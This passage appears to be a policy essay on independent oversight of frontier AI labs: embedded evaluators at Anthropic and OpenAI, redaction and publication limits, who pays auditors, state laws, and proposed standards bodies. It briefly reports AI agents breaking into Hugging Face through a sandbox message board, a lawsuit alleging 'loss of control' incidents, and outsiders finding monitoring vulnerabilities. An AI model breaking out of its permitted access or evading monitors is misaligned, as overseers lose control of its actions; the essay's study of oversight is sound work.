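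A test of a model can miss dangers in the environment where the model runs. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 9 July 2026, that covered deception, sabotage and scheming (secretly pursuing goals the developers don't share). Two days later, OpenAI's agents, some of them running on Sol, broke into Hugging Face. The assessment's listed scope doesn't include the sandbox or the agents' message board, so even an excellent assessment of Sol could have missed the route they took. Apollo has also called for outside assessments of training runs.

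METR has looked at internal use as well as release. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. Without that assurance, readers couldn't tell whether a redaction hid a trade secret or the main evidence against a claim.

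In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed little risk of catastrophe by automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that the evaluators read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public report, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. The exchange seems to have changed the written argument, but Opus 4.6 had already been out for about three months, and there is no sign that the exchange changed a training run.

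OpenAI told the evaluators who reviewed its monitoring that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. Outsiders therefore have to trust OpenAI about whether the fixes worked.

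METR reports that one of its staff also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Neither exercise measured a miss rate, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities remained. But one or two outsiders found problems within weeks, even though both companies had employees working on these systems full time.

### The promise of employee-like access

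In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to frontier AI companies, with offices, badges and company laptops. He committed Anthropic to this immediately, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work at the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that the team's six members have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material.

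Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing a chapter of the August Risk Report and is in a tier of reviewers that need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consulting firm, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

OpenAI's November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behaviour, gave the most detailed account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff will examine some of OpenAI's alignment tests, a handful of models, safety case documents and many transcripts of earlier runs. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on any request for further access. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to employee-like access.

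Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, including models still in training, which are the ones that someone approving a run most needs to know about. However, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full, unredacted findings, so the directors could act on results that the public never sees. Transluce can also report publicly which access requests OpenAI refused.

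Apollo Research has a larger team and more time. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their safeguards and whether anyone would notice. Under a condition Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

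Employees who are not on an approved list can contact Apollo's team, but the team must inform OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This may discourage the people with the most useful information from coming forward. An evaluator who could speak freely to any engineer, or read the company's Slack messages, would have had a better chance of learning about the agents' message board before the July break-in.

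OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Evaluators can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. METR will choose its own priorities within OpenAI's largest RL run. However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the assessment is less extensive than METR proposed. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right.

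METR has published two assessments of Anthropic, both described earlier, since its team began working inside the company. OpenAI's four evaluators have yet to publish their reports.

#### Findings that arrive in time

The earlier invented gate stopped about 27 of every 100 serious problems. Another 66 got through because they never appeared in the evidence, reviewers overlooked them, or nobody mentioned them. If an embedded evaluator found a third of those 66 during the run, and managers acted on 80% of what the evaluator raised, the gate would stop another

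66 × 1/3 × 0.8 ≈ 18,

for a total of about 45. An evaluator who reported the same problems after the run would add nothing to this figure, though the next run might be safer. METR's November review of Anthropic's Risk Report, for example, came too late for a six-week run that started in July.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is sensible when the problem is a security hole that an attacker could use. It is harder to justify when an evaluator finds that a company has misdescribed its safeguards, because the public can't hold the company to account for something the public doesn't know about. In both cases, the evaluator could immediately tell the people who approve the training run.

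### Secrets and money

The Argentine newspaper El Cronista reported that the September promises surprised staff at both companies, and that some feared outsiders could compromise the security of the companies' most valuable technology. One person called the plan a source of "conflict". OpenAI had recently been restricting its own employees' access, partly to stop a dishonest employee from tampering with its systems.

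The concern about theft is reasonable, since each additional person with access is another possible route for a thief or a rival, but evaluators can learn a lot without being able to copy a model. During the summer review at OpenAI, staff accompanied the two researchers, and the researchers' company devices never left the building. Restrictions like these reduce the risk of theft without limiting which logs evaluators may read or which employees they may meet. Miles Brundage, who now runs a research institute for AI evaluation, said that most outside organisations have far less access than the lowest-ranking full-time employee. He thinks changing this across the industry will probably require a binding mandate.

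Who chooses and pays the evaluators also matters. Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported much more truthfully when factories could no longer choose or pay them, and OpenAI and Anthropic still choose their evaluators. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, apart from computing power, equipment and office space. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and relies on individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused METR of having ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no donations from AI companies' employees either and that its staff must declare conflicts of interest.

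Accenture's position is more difficult. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reported that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work but concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it could have reasons beyond the fee to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

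### Following the rules and being safe

An audit can establish that a company followed its framework without showing that a training run is safe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not generally require approval before a run starts, so an auditor could truthfully report full compliance even if nobody had reviewed a dangerous run before it started. An audit may also find a violation when the run itself is safe, for example if a team files its safety case a day late.

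Compliance is easier to audit than safety because the auditor can compare records with a written requirement. To judge whether a run is safe, the auditor has to decide whether the evidence supports the safety case, and may need to run new tests. A company can make the compliance audit easier to pass by writing a weaker framework, so a useful auditor would also consider whether the framework is adequate.

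David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told El Cronista that relying only on evaluations gets the burden of proof backwards, because it treats AI systems as safe until someone shows that they are dangerous. His objection applies most clearly to an evaluator who searches for problems for six weeks and finds none. It is weaker if the developer must first make the case for safety and the evaluator can reject it, though rejecting it would have little effect unless the evaluator could also delay the run.

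#### What the laws ask for

California's SB 53 requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models and to send summaries to the state every quarter. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law doesn't specify what developers should disclose about that use.

New York's RAISE Act will also require developers to report to regulators. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

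Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must describe how they have used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also make someone responsible for assessing whether their management of severe risks is adequate, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. This assessment goes beyond checking compliance, but the company can decide who does it, so an internal auditor could qualify. The code doesn't require an outsider to approve a training run.

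Charnock and colleagues suggest more specific disclosures, such as what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and how. Regulators could receive sensitive details privately while the public gets a summary. Outsiders would learn more about the approval chain than they would from a statement that the company has one, but regulators would still depend on the company's measurements unless someone could check them.

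A law could go further and guarantee access for evaluators. Amodei wants federal legislation to require permanent embedded evaluators and third-party audits. If the law also let someone other than the company choose the evaluators and auditors, developers would lose the advantage of choosing their own, which they have under every voluntary agreement described here.

Outsiders can also obtain evidence through the courts. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegations remain unproven. Lawyers in a civil case can usually demand internal documents, which an invited evaluator can't, but they get them long after the run.

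### The White House accord and an industry standards body

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise of employee-like access, and worried that the company was retreating from that promise.

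Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a more formal arrangement in July. He wants a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises US brokerage firms under government oversight. AI companies would fund it, and independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved reliable, models might later have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

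The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan, according to the South African site TechCentral. Amodei preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. At the time of the proposal, nobody had settled how the body would enforce its decisions or what it would do about Chinese developers. Tom Wheeler, a former US communications regulator, objected that a standard without penalties is only a suggestion. Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026.

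In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide for two weeks by placing them under export controls days after their launch. Anthropic complained that there had been no rules or procedure to follow. The body Hassabis proposes would make such decisions more predictable and could keep a dangerous model off the market. But it would test a model only after most of its training was over, too late to prevent a break-in during training.
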